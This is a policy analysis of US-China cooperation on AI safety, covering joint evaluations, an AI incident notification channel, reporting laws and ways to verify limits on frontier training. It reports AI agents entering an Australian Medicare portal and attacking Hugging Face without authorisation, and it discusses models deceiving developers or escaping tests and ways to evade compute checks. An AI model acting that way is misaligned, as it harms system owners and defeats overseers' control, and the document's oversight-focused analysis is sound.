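Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues use this case to show that a leader may help a rival when both would suffer from an accident and the explanation gives away no important secrets. They then ask what each kind of technical cooperation on AI would put at risk, and consider four dangers:

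- Safety research could make AI more capable everywhere, because some methods that make a model safer also make it more useful.
- A rival could gain more than its partner and narrow the gap.
- The work could expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid or its knowledge of weapons.
- A rival could abuse its access, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

The paper compares four areas of work. Protocols are written procedures and good practices, such as a common outline for companies' safety frameworks. Verification research is the search for ways to confirm claims about a model or a data centre. Infrastructure means shared software and computing power, and evaluations are tests of AI systems.

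| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Rival gains more | Other secrets exposed | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification research | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

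Bucknall and colleagues conclude that rivals would find it easier to cooperate on protocols and verification research than on infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't advise against cooperating on infrastructure or evaluations. The network's experience is consistent with this, since its members run evaluations together but are mostly close partners rather than rivals.

The ratings are the authors' judgements, and none of the authors lists a Chinese institution, so Chinese officials might rate the same risks differently. The paper also leaves the benefits of sharing for later research, which matters for the ranking. Protocols are safe to share largely because they record what everyone already knows, so a government may also learn less from them. Evaluations are too broad a category for one rating. A test for biased answers reveals almost nothing sensitive, but the questions in a test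 for biological weapons can themselves be dangerous.

### A test for biological misuse

Suppose an American and a Chinese institute each want to know how much a model could help a beginner make a dangerous pathogen. Each writes 200 questions about the laboratory problems that beginners usually fail to solve, and specialists grade the model's answers.

The first of the four dangers is small here, because a test measures a model without improving it, although developers sometimes train their models to do well on a known test. The second is more serious, because testers use techniques that bring out the most a model can do, and a rival could use them to get more from its own models. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which began as a simple instruction and is now part of how some models work.

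The test questions are the main problem. Together they show which obstacles specialists consider most important, and the grading notes show how to overcome them. A leak could help a terrorist group as well as a rival state, and the questions might also reveal what a country's defence laboratories know. A "moderate" rating for the risk of exposing secrets therefore looks too low. The institutes would also want to test a version of the model without its safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what it knows. A developer would be reluctant to give a rival government access to that version.

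The two institutes can still cooperate if they separate the test into its parts. They could agree on how many attempts the model gets, which tools it may use, who grades the answers and how to compare a beginner who has the model with one who has only the internet. These are what Bucknall and colleagues call protocols, and the American centre's draft guide to measuring "uplift" already addresses similar questions. The institutes could also share the software that runs the test while each keeps its own questions secret.

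The American and Chinese institutes would then need to find out whether their secret questions are equally hard. Both could test the same open-weight model. With 200 questions on each side, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 10 points. So if the model answered 60 percent of the American questions correctly and 45 percent of the Chinese ones, the institutes could conclude that the Chinese questions were harder for this model or that the Chinese graders were stricter. Exchanging these scores would reveal nothing about either country's unreleased models. The institutes should still keep the scores confidential, so that criminals don't learn which free model is best at biology.

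The institutes would have to repeat this calibration with several models, because a gap of 15 points on one model might be 5 points on another that learned from different data. Bucknall and colleagues also mention running tests inside a sealed computing environment that keeps the test data private. In principle, a Chinese institute could then test an American model without showing its questions to the developer or seeing the model's weights. Both sides would have to trust the hardware, though, and someone would still have to grade answers that might contain dangerous instructions.

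Even a partial exchange would help, because public evidence on this risk is limited. The UN panel says it can't yet draw confident conclusions about the use of AI by terrorists and criminals to make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues write that it is still difficult to judge how much practical barriers, such as obtaining materials, hinder attackers. The two institutes would still have to agree on whether to measure how much a model helps an attacker or whether it produces forbidden text, but they could do that without sharing any test questions.

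## Warning other governments of AI incidents

Joint tests and scientific reports take months, but if an AI agent from one country starts damaging computers in another, the second government needs to know within days or even hours. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up an incident channel for such cases, but they have not said publicly who will run it or which events it will cover. Some laws already require AI companies to report incidents, though mostly to their own regulators and not to the country where the harm occurs.

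### The parts of an incident channel

Governments that want an incident channel have to settle five things:

| Part | Question | Cautious answer | More open answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which events require a warning? | Proven damage in the other country | Any serious loss of control over a frontier model, even inside a laboratory |
| Sender and receiver | Who talks to whom? | Two senior officials | Technical offices with staff on duty day and night |
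| Speed | How soon? | After an investigation | Within hours of the first good evidence, with corrections later |
| Content | What does the sender reveal? | That something happened, and where | Technical traces that help the receiver find and stop the model |
| Use | What may the receiver do with it? | Defend itself against this incident only | Also investigate, publish or punish |

The design choices for a warning system depend on each other. A warning sent within hours will often contain mistakes, so a fast channel needs a way to correct them. If minor incidents also trigger warnings, the warnings need to go to a technical office, because a president can't deal with ten of them a week. A sender will reveal more if the receiver has promised not to use the information for sanctions or chip controls.

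Governments would probably find it hardest to agree on which AI incidents require a warning. The International Health Regulations offer a practical model. A government that detects an outbreak asks whether it is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to limits on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of making that assessment. In a similar test for AI incidents, governments could ask whether the damage is serious, whether the model did something nobody intended, whether it could do the same in other countries, and whether another government might mistake the event for an attack. Rival governments could use such a test without first agreeing on a full list of AI dangers.

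### From Geneva to the White House

At the Geneva talks on 14 May 2024, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology, and the two sides issued no joint statement.

At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of specialists published a week later, treated the potential of the newly announced channels as uncertain.

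US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the idea of an incident channel public on 20 September, after talks in New York with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng. Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (ABC News, *Bessent*, 2026). He wanted the world's two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency". China's state news agency reported only that the two men had discussed AI issues. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the negotiators kept chip export controls out of the talks and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal.

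A day later Bessent told the American broadcaster CNBC that the two sides had agreed to open a hotline or "incident line", and that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months, according to 凤凰网's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026). On 24 September China's commerce ministry confirmed that He and Bessent had led a "first dialogue" on AI, as CCTV News reported. It was the first within the two countries' trade consultations. Officials responsible for the economy led it, whereas the two governments had sent diplomats and White House staff to their earlier AI talks in Geneva.

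Both governments announced the dialogue and the channel on 26 September, after Xi's state visit. But on 3 October, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reported that Bessent still "plans to propose" a notification process and thought Beijing would agree. Bessent may have given the interview before the summit. Or the leaders may have agreed to have a channel and left the rules for using it to later talks, which would fit everything else the two governments have published.

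In the same interview, on *The Axios Show*, Bessent said his talks with He had covered AI agents that nobody controls, and criminals or terrorists who use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Bessent thought China's attitude had changed because it had underestimated its own open models. He cited an incident in which Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to the American company Anthropic. If Bessent is right, Beijing wants warnings for its own protection, which is a better reason than a summit promise to expect it to use the channel.

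### Two descriptions of one agreement

Each government announced the agreement in its own words. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the American version from The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese version below comes from Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

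| | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the dialogue | Risks and benefits of "super intelligence (SI)" | Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI-related incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

The difference in names is harmless as long as officials treat the two terms as synonyms, as the Trump administration does. But outside the administration, "superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than any human. In a dispute, an official who wanted to avoid sending a warning could therefore argue that an ordinary chatbot was not SI.

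The term "AI-related incidents" could be too broad. According to Brown, China's spy chief warned in September that AI could be used for "cognitive" warfare against the government. Beijing might therefore regard a flood of AI-written criticism of the Communist Party as an incident and expect Washington to act on it. American officials would see most of that criticism as free speech. Bessent's original proposal covered only incidents that could affect national security, which excluded many such cases, but neither description of the final agreement includes that limit. Even that limit would not settle which incidents count, because Beijing considers political stability part of national security.

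Kratsios also limited the agreement by writing that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. A communication line used only for warnings is compatible with that limit, but a joint office that investigated incidents might not be.

### What the November talks were to settle

On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. According to a syndicated report on ChinaTechNews.com, his aims for the dialogue were to guard against shared risks, to exchange good practice on testing models before release and keeping human judgment in command, and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Preventing misunderstandings is the classic purpose of a hotline. A government that sees an unexplained intrusion in its power grid has to guess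 whether it is an attack, an accident or a crime, and a quick message can prevent a wrong guess.

Bessent wanted the United States and China to promptly warn each other about serious incidents involving their own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The proposal doesn't specify who would staff the alert line or what would happen after an alert.

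Chinese expectations were more detailed. They appear in 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that time had been very short in September, so the two countries planned to take up specifics in November. The post expected three subjects:

- How to classify and grade AI risks, including what counts as a "major risk" and which behaviour by a model amounts to a serious loss of control.
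- Which incidents each side must report, how quickly, what information it must share and what follows if it fails to do so.
- How to bring AI into wider exchanges between the two countries and let more governments be heard.

The second subject covers what should trigger a warning, how quickly it should be sent, what it should contain, and a penalty for failing to send one. It leaves out who would send and receive warnings and what the receiver could do with them. The penalty would be hard to enforce, because whoever is supposed to send the warning usually knows about the incident first and can deny having known. 玉渊谭天 also argues that without reports, nobody can build up the record of cases needed to learn how the risks are changing. By this reasoning, governments should also report near misses, which an emergency hotline would normally leave out.

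There is no public record that the November exchange took place. Trump and Xi did discuss AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xinhua reported that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks, but the Xinhua account mentions neither a session of the dialogue nor the channel. Bessent listed the trip's achievements a day later, and AsiaOne reported his remarks on military decisions but nothing about an incident line. On 24 November Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese business publication Caixin, still described the dialogue as set for November. Officials may have met without announcing it. If they did not meet, the December meeting in Miami is the next obvious occasion.

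### Existing duties to report

Companies already have to report some AI incidents, under rules that are much more precise than the American and Chinese announcements.

In February 2025, the OECD published a common reporting framework, a form with 29 items (seven of them compulsory) on matters such as what happened, who was harmed and which AI system was involved. The OECD counts an event as an incident if an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment, and as a "hazard" if it could plausibly lead to such harm. The framework would let an Australian and a Japanese regulator compare their records, but it does not require anyone to report incidents or share records, and it sets no deadline.

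**The EU AI Act** requires the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The code of practice sets deadlines for a first report, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

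- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment

The company then has to send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. This handles the conflict between speed and accuracy quite well, because the first report can be short and the company can correct it later.

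California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a higher threshold. Large developers and some smaller ones must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers theft of or tampering with model weights that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

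| | Who hears first | Can a warning reach another country? |
|---|---|---|
| OECD framework | Whoever adopts the form | Only if that body chooses to share it |
| EU AI Act and code | The AI Office | Yes, within the EU; beyond it, only under a confidentiality agreement |
| California's SB 53 | The state's emergency office | The office may inform the federal government, but has no duty to inform a foreign one |
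| US-China channel | The other government | Yes, but only between the two countries, and nobody has published its rules |

Only the European system has a regular way for incident reports to cross borders, since one office receives reports about models that people use in all 27 member states. The AI Act also allows, but does not require, the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it, so an Australian minister couldn't rely on being warned.

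Separate lines between every pair of the UN's 193 members would be unrealistic because 18,528 would be needed, while a central office that relayed warnings would need only 193. ABC News quoted George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, as saying that the American and Chinese mechanism could set a precedent for others. Companies have also proposed a global alert system. Under either approach, most countries would depend on a hub or an ally to pass warnings on.

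### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government learned of it in September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

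Going by the months alone, between 63 and 121 days passed before the government knew. During that time, Australian officials could not check for themselves whether the agent had copied records, close the route it had used, or look for the same weakness in other portals.

Whether a warning would have been due depends on the threshold:

| Threshold | Does the breach meet it? |
|---|---|
| An AI agent enters another government's system without permission | Yes, as soon as it got in |
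| OECD definition of an incident | Yes, if it violated patients' privacy; otherwise it was probably a hazard |
| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | Arguable, because the effects were minor |
| Bessent's proposal of 20 September, an incident that could affect national security | Doubtful, although it was a government system |
| California's critical safety incident | Almost certainly not, unless the agent also deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a much higher catastrophic risk |

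Thresholds based on harm work poorly for breaches, because a breach can look minor until somebody has investigated it. An agent that reaches a health database and takes nothing has still shown that it can get in. A threshold based on unauthorised entry avoids this problem. It also leaves the company less to judge, since the company only has to establish where the agent went and whether it had permission.

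A model channel with that trigger could have worked like this:

1. OpenAI confirms that its agent entered the portal. It has 24 hours to tell a contact office in the US government.
2. The American office has another 24 hours to tell its Australian counterpart.
3. The message gives the portal's address, the times of entry, the accounts and internet addresses the agent used, and whether OpenAI has stopped it. It leaves out the model's design, its training and its test scores.
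4. Australia closes the route, preserves its logs and can ask questions. It may inform affected patients, but agrees not to publish technical details until other countries have checked their own systems.
5. OpenAI corrects and completes the report as it learns more.

Australia would have known within two days of OpenAI confirming the breach, but the breach itself happened earlier. If OpenAI had taken ten weeks to notice what its agent had done, the channel would have saved much less time. The total delay includes the time the company takes to notice the incident, the time it takes to report it to its home government, and the time that government takes to warn others. An agreement between governments directly shortens only the last of these.

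Australia and the United States are also close allies whose intelligence and cybersecurity agencies talk constantly, so they already had a way to communicate in June. Either OpenAI had not told the American government, or the American government had not told Australia. A duty to report would have helped more than another communication channel. Australia's data-breach law could not serve this purpose because it requires the organisation that holds the data to report a breach, and an organisation can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed.

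The same threshold would apply in reverse. If an agent built by a Chinese company entered an Australian portal, the Chinese government would have to send the warning, but Australia is not a party to the channel between China and the United States. The US government might pass the message on, but the published descriptions of the channel don't require it to.

### Lessons from nuclear and military hotlines

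Berkowitz reported in September that some people have compared the new channel to a Cold War "red telephone". The original line between Washington and Moscow was a teleprinter, which the two governments agreed to set up in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, when important messages had taken hours to arrive. They chose text so that leaders would have time to think and translators could work accurately. Operators on both sides tested the line every hour.

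During the Six-Day War of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, and President Lyndon Johnson used the Washington–Moscow hotline to tell Soviet leaders that American aircraft were flying towards it to investigate. The Soviet navy was nearby and could have mistaken the flight for an attack. A warning about an AI incident could help prevent a similar mistake if, for example, a fault caused an American AI agent to start scanning Chinese power stations.

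A later agreement is a closer model for an AI channel. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. Neither had to establish fault before giving notice, and either could ask the other about an unexplained event. In 1987 they agreed to set up risk reduction centres, staffed around the clock, which have sent routine notices of missile launches and inspections. These messages keep the staff in practice and let a government notice early if the other side stops answering. Kelly and colleagues argue that Washington and Beijing likewise need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis.

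In 2013, the United States and Russia began using their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres to warn each other about cyber incidents. The Obama administration used them in October 2016 to object to Russian interference in the American election. Russia received the message but denied involvement. The channel delivered the accusation but couldn't settle whether it was true, and it probably couldn't settle the matter if Beijing suspected that an American "rogue agent" was really an intelligence operation.

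The United States and China have a worse record of communicating during crises. After an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in April 2001, Chinese officials did not take the American ambassador's calls for hours. The two defence ministries agreed on a direct telephone link in 2008. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon on 4 February 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, who declined. China's defence ministry said that the American use of force had not created the right atmosphere for talks.

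One common explanation for China's failure to answer crisis messages is that its officers can't respond without instructions from the Party leadership. Another is that Beijing uses silence to show displeasure. If the first is right, technical staff would need permission to acknowledge a message and pass on basic facts at once. That would not help if the leadership had chosen not to answer. China also cancelled several military talks with the United States in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and the two countries' presidents agreed to restore them only in November 2023. An AI channel that depends on trade talks could similarly be suspended in a dispute over tariffs.

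Some calls have worked. General Mark Milley, then the highest-ranking American officer, phoned his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 and January 2021 to assure him that the United States was not about to attack. The two men already had a working relationship, which supports the argument for regular contact.

The best legal precedent for a wider warning channel is the convention that governments adopted after the Chernobyl accident. The reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union publicly acknowledged the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. The convention, adopted that September, requires a state to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. China and the United States both belong to it. But any country downwind can measure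 radiation, so a government that stays silent about a nuclear accident is likely to be found out. An AI agent may leave traces only in the logs of the company that runs it and the system it enters, and Australia apparently had no comparable way to detect one.

### Exposed weaknesses, false alarms and silence

A government's main reason to stay silent about an AI incident is that a warning would expose its weaknesses. If Beijing reports that one of its models escaped a test environment, Washington learns that the model is capable enough to escape and that the safeguards failed. According to Chow, former American officials said in July that AI safety talks would give the United States valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. The prospect of that insight gives Washington a good reason to take part, but it gives Beijing an equally good reason to say as little as possible.

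A government can reveal less by limiting what a warning contains. The receiver of the Medicare warning needed internet addresses and times, not an explanation of the model. But when an incident happens inside a laboratory and has no foreign victim, even disclosing that it happened is revealing, as in Ding's model of warnings between rivals. The two governments would do better to begin with incidents that have already crossed a border. The victim may discover those anyway, so the sender reveals less by reporting them.

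Even accurate monitoring software can raise far more false alarms than real ones. If a company runs a million agent sessions a day, one of which really breaks into an outside system, and its software wrongly flags only one harmless session in 10,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms for the one real case. A foreign government that received all of them would soon start ignoring the channel, so a person at the company has to check first, which takes time. Graded warnings can help. An "unconfirmed" message would be a request to check a particular system, and a "confirmed" one would justify shutting it down.

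A true warning can also fail to reach the people who need it after their government has received it. In January 1995, Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile attack, and President Boris Yeltsin activated the case used to authorise a nuclear strike. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks before, but the notice had not reached the radar operators. An AI warning sent to the US Treasury or China's trade negotiators would have to be passed on several times before it reached the engineers at a power company. Both governments would need to practise relaying such warnings within their own countries.

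Deliberately false warnings are harder to deal with. A state caught hacking a rival could claim that an AI agent had acted by itself, and a warning channel would give it a respectable way to make that claim. The receiver could ask for the agent's logs, but the sender could forge them or refuse to provide them. The sender could make the same excuse without a channel, though. A record of earlier warnings would at least let the receiver check whether the sender had reported its past accidents before they were discovered.

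The most serious weakness, as the Medicare case suggests, is that governments can pass on only what companies tell them. In the interview Brown reported, Bessent called the American government's model reviews voluntary and said the laboratories have to accept responsibility. A voluntary approach may work for testing before release, when a company wants official approval, but it is less likely to work after an accident, when a report could bring lawsuits, lost customers and an investigation. California can fine a company for failing to report, but only for incidents above its very high threshold.

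Since November 2025, most network operators in China have had four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident to Chinese authorities, and operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour. These rules mainly protect networks in China, so they may not apply when a Chinese company's AI agent breaks into a system abroad.

Aviation offers one model for making reporting less risky. Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to a programme run by NASA. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. Governments could offer AI developers similar protection from fines if they report incidents promptly, while leaving victims free to sue. The protection should not cover a company that hides an incident until somebody else finds it.

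Open-weight models need a different arrangement, because their developer often can't see what users do with them. If a criminal in a third country runs a modified copy of Kimi, Moonshot may have no logs and nothing to report. The victim or another AI company would probably notice first, as Anthropic may have done when Kimi sent it Chinese data. Bessent's formula, in which each side warns about its own models, would miss such cases. The channel would have to let either government report incidents involving the other's models and ask for help tracing them.

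Even a well-run channel can warn governments only after something has gone wrong. Abiri therefore calls the incident mechanism a good first step, and argues that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. He also thinks an idea that has already become US policy stands in the way of that discussion.

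## Proposed limits on frontier AI and how compliance could be checked

Scientists, UN officials and AI companies have proposed limits on what developers may build or release. The proposals differ in what they would forbid and in what an inspector would have to see to verify compliance. Very large training runs are the easiest to check, because they take tens of thousands of specialised chips and as much electricity as a town. Checking what a company does with a trained model is much harder.

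### From red lines to an inspectorate

In September 2025 more than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*. They asked governments to agree on binding limits by the end of 2026. The French group CeSIA led the campaign with the Future Society and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, The Verge Today reports. The organisers left the choice of limits to governments but gave examples, such as bans on AI control over nuclear launches, systems that copy themselves without permission, and systems that people can't shut down. By early December 2026, governments had not agreed on any such list.

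Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, has also called for red lines. Companies now mostly report on themselves, and he wants independent checks that they respect the red lines.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a more gradual approach to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the meeting as the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Amodei would start with a ban on AI-made biological weapons, then add verification, and then a global alert system. Verification would include common standards for testing, according to *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026). The alert system would extend to everyone what Washington and Beijing have agreed to set up between themselves.

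The ban by itself would change little, because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids its members, including the United States and China, from developing such weapons by any means. But the convention has no inspectors, and the United States rejected a draft inspection system in 2001. A new ban would add to the convention mainly if it required governments to make developers test their models, so Amodei's second step would have to follow the first very closely.

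His essay of 12 September asks for much more. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a target nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposes three steps:

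1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its training and report incidents.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with their governments' support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic committed to the first step and has since begun working with such evaluators. The sequel, published in November, proposes US legislation that would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors without people. Amodei still rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable.

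Companies haven't agreed on what "pacing" would limit. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) mentions models' capabilities, computing power, and the division of resources between running current models and developing new ones. An inspector could check a limit on computing power from outside the company, at least roughly, but would need to know what the company's AI agents had been doing to check a limit on automated research.

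OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, calls on the United States to lead an international effort on standards. The standards would cover how much research a company's AI does by itself, which automated work should trigger immediate human review, and how to grade and report incidents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*). An OpenAI official said the incident standards should apply to tests as well as real-world events (Curi, 2026, *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways*). OpenAI says the standards would not be licences or approval requirements, and that each government could decide whether to put them into law.

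In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed a stronger system, with an authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The authority could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment for projects above some threshold of capability or computing power. Each country would still decide what an AI may say, which would keep the authority out of the dispute over political content. Yoshua Bengio's request to the Security Council was closer to that proposal. He asked for licensing of frontier AI, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*.

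| Proposal | Main demand | What an inspector would need to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Binding prohibitions | Models' behaviour and, for some limits, military command systems |
| Amodei at the Security Council | No AI help with biological weapons | Test results and safeguards |
| Amodei's essays | Slower gains in capability | Training runs and research inside the company |
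| OpenAI's standards | Common measurements and incident reports | Research records and incident logs |
| An agency like the IAEA | Inspections and limits above a threshold | Chips, electricity use and the models themselves |

### What inspectors could look for

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules for AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. A government that wanted to cheat would have to defeat several of these at once.

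**Counting chips.** Few factories can make advanced AI chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them. If manufacturers registered the serial number and buyer of every chip, inspectors could compare the register with the chips in a data centre. They would only need to check a random sample. If 1 percent of the registered chips were missing, a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. But this check would miss chips that were never registered, so China's own factories would have to report too.

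Software can also help verify a chip's location. In 2025, Nvidia developed an optional program that estimates it from the delay in the chip's messages to the company's servers. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer.

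Governments can carry out some checks without the other side's permission. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), an explainer for general readers, separates these unilateral methods from bilateral ones. For example, satellites can photograph a large data centre's cooling equipment and power lines, but the images don't show what it is computing.

In the European Union, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that training a model has taken or will take more than 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, imposed a similar duty at 10²⁶ operations. A report is not proof by itself, but it gives inspectors a specific claim to test, and a false report is a clearer violation than failing to report.

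**Hardware that attests to its work.** An attestation is a statement that a chip signs with a secret key. Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed a way in 2023 to check a training run with chips that record what they do. A version with signatures would work roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip and publishes a matching key that anyone can use to check its signature.
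2. During training, the chip regularly computes a short digital fingerprint of the model's weights and signs it.
3. The company gives the fingerprints to the inspector and keeps the weights themselves.
4. The inspector picks a few stretches of training at random. A computer that both sides trust repeats them and compares the fingerprints.

The inspector learns whether the company trained the model as declared, without taking a copy of it. But even when nobody cheats, two computers can round numbers differently, and a tiny difference changes the fingerprint. A cheat could also steal the secret key. In October 2025 researchers extracted signing keys from current server processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. They had physical access to the machines, as a government would to its own data centres.

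Inspectors could look for AI training from outside the chips by installing taps on network cables and sensors that measure electricity use. The taps would be useful because thousands of chips training one model have to exchange updates constantly, while chips answering customers' questions exchange much less. This approach avoids having to trust the chip's manufacturer, but someone still has to guard the devices against tampering.

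Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Whistleblowers can report what the evaluators don't see, and a large project is hard to keep secret because it needs so many employees. But someone who tells a foreign inspector about a secret state project may go to prison, so whistleblowers are more useful for catching a company that deceives its government than for catching a government that cheats.

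### How large was the training run?

Suppose an inspector finds 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, about that of Nvidia's H100 at 16-bit precision. The company says it used them for 90 days at 40 percent utilisation, meaning they did 40 percent of the work possible at peak speed.

Operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

= 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400)

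≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵

This is three times the European threshold, and the company would have crossed that threshold on day 29. An inspector who came every six months could find out months late, and slow detection makes cheating more attractive.

If the inspector knows only the number of chips and days, he can still calculate the most computation the site could have done. At full utilisation, that is 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations at 16-bit precision, or about 1.6 × 10²⁶ at 8-bit precision, which these chips process about twice as fast. He can't tell from this whether the company trained one model, trained fifty small ones or answered customers' questions for three months.

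He could also miss a run altogether:

- If the company splits the same run among four sites, each performs about 0.78 × 10²⁵ operations, below the threshold. The inspector would have to add up the sites or find the traffic between them.
- If a country has 500,000 such chips and inspectors account for 98 percent, the missing 2 percent are enough for the entire run.
- If a company uses distillation, it can obtain much of a stronger model's ability with far fewer operations.

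Larger runs are harder to hide. At the same utilisation, a 90-day run of 10²⁷ operations would need about 320,000 of these chips. With servers and cooling, they might draw 450 megawatts, as much as a fair-sized power station produces. The 10,000-chip site would draw about 14 megawatts, which could be mistaken for the demand of an ordinary industrial estate.

### What is ready now

Governments could begin with reports, visits and chip registers, which need agreement more than new technology. The more private forms of checking will take longer. Baker and colleagues caution that some of the technology they describe has yet to be built or stress-tested, and Singer calls the science of verification "nascent". Even a finished chip design would take years to reach most data centres, because operators would have to replace their old chips.

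| Method | Possible now | Needs more work |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register and visits | Record new sales and check samples | Find chips sold before the register or smuggled since |
| Reports of large runs | Already law in the EU | Checks that the reports are true |
| Location checks | Rough distance from a trusted server | Protection against tampering by the owner |
| Signed records from chips | Limited checks of software on some current chips | Proof of a whole training run against a hostile government |
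| Network taps and power sensors | Trials in cooperative data centres | Devices that both rivals trust |
| Evaluators and whistleblowers | Access by contract, as at Anthropic | Legal protection across borders |

Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies have signed a statement calling for tools to pace automated AI research, according to Leicht and Singer. The tools would be useful even without a treaty, because American companies also need to know whether domestic rivals are keeping a promise to slow down.

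### How far the nuclear comparison holds

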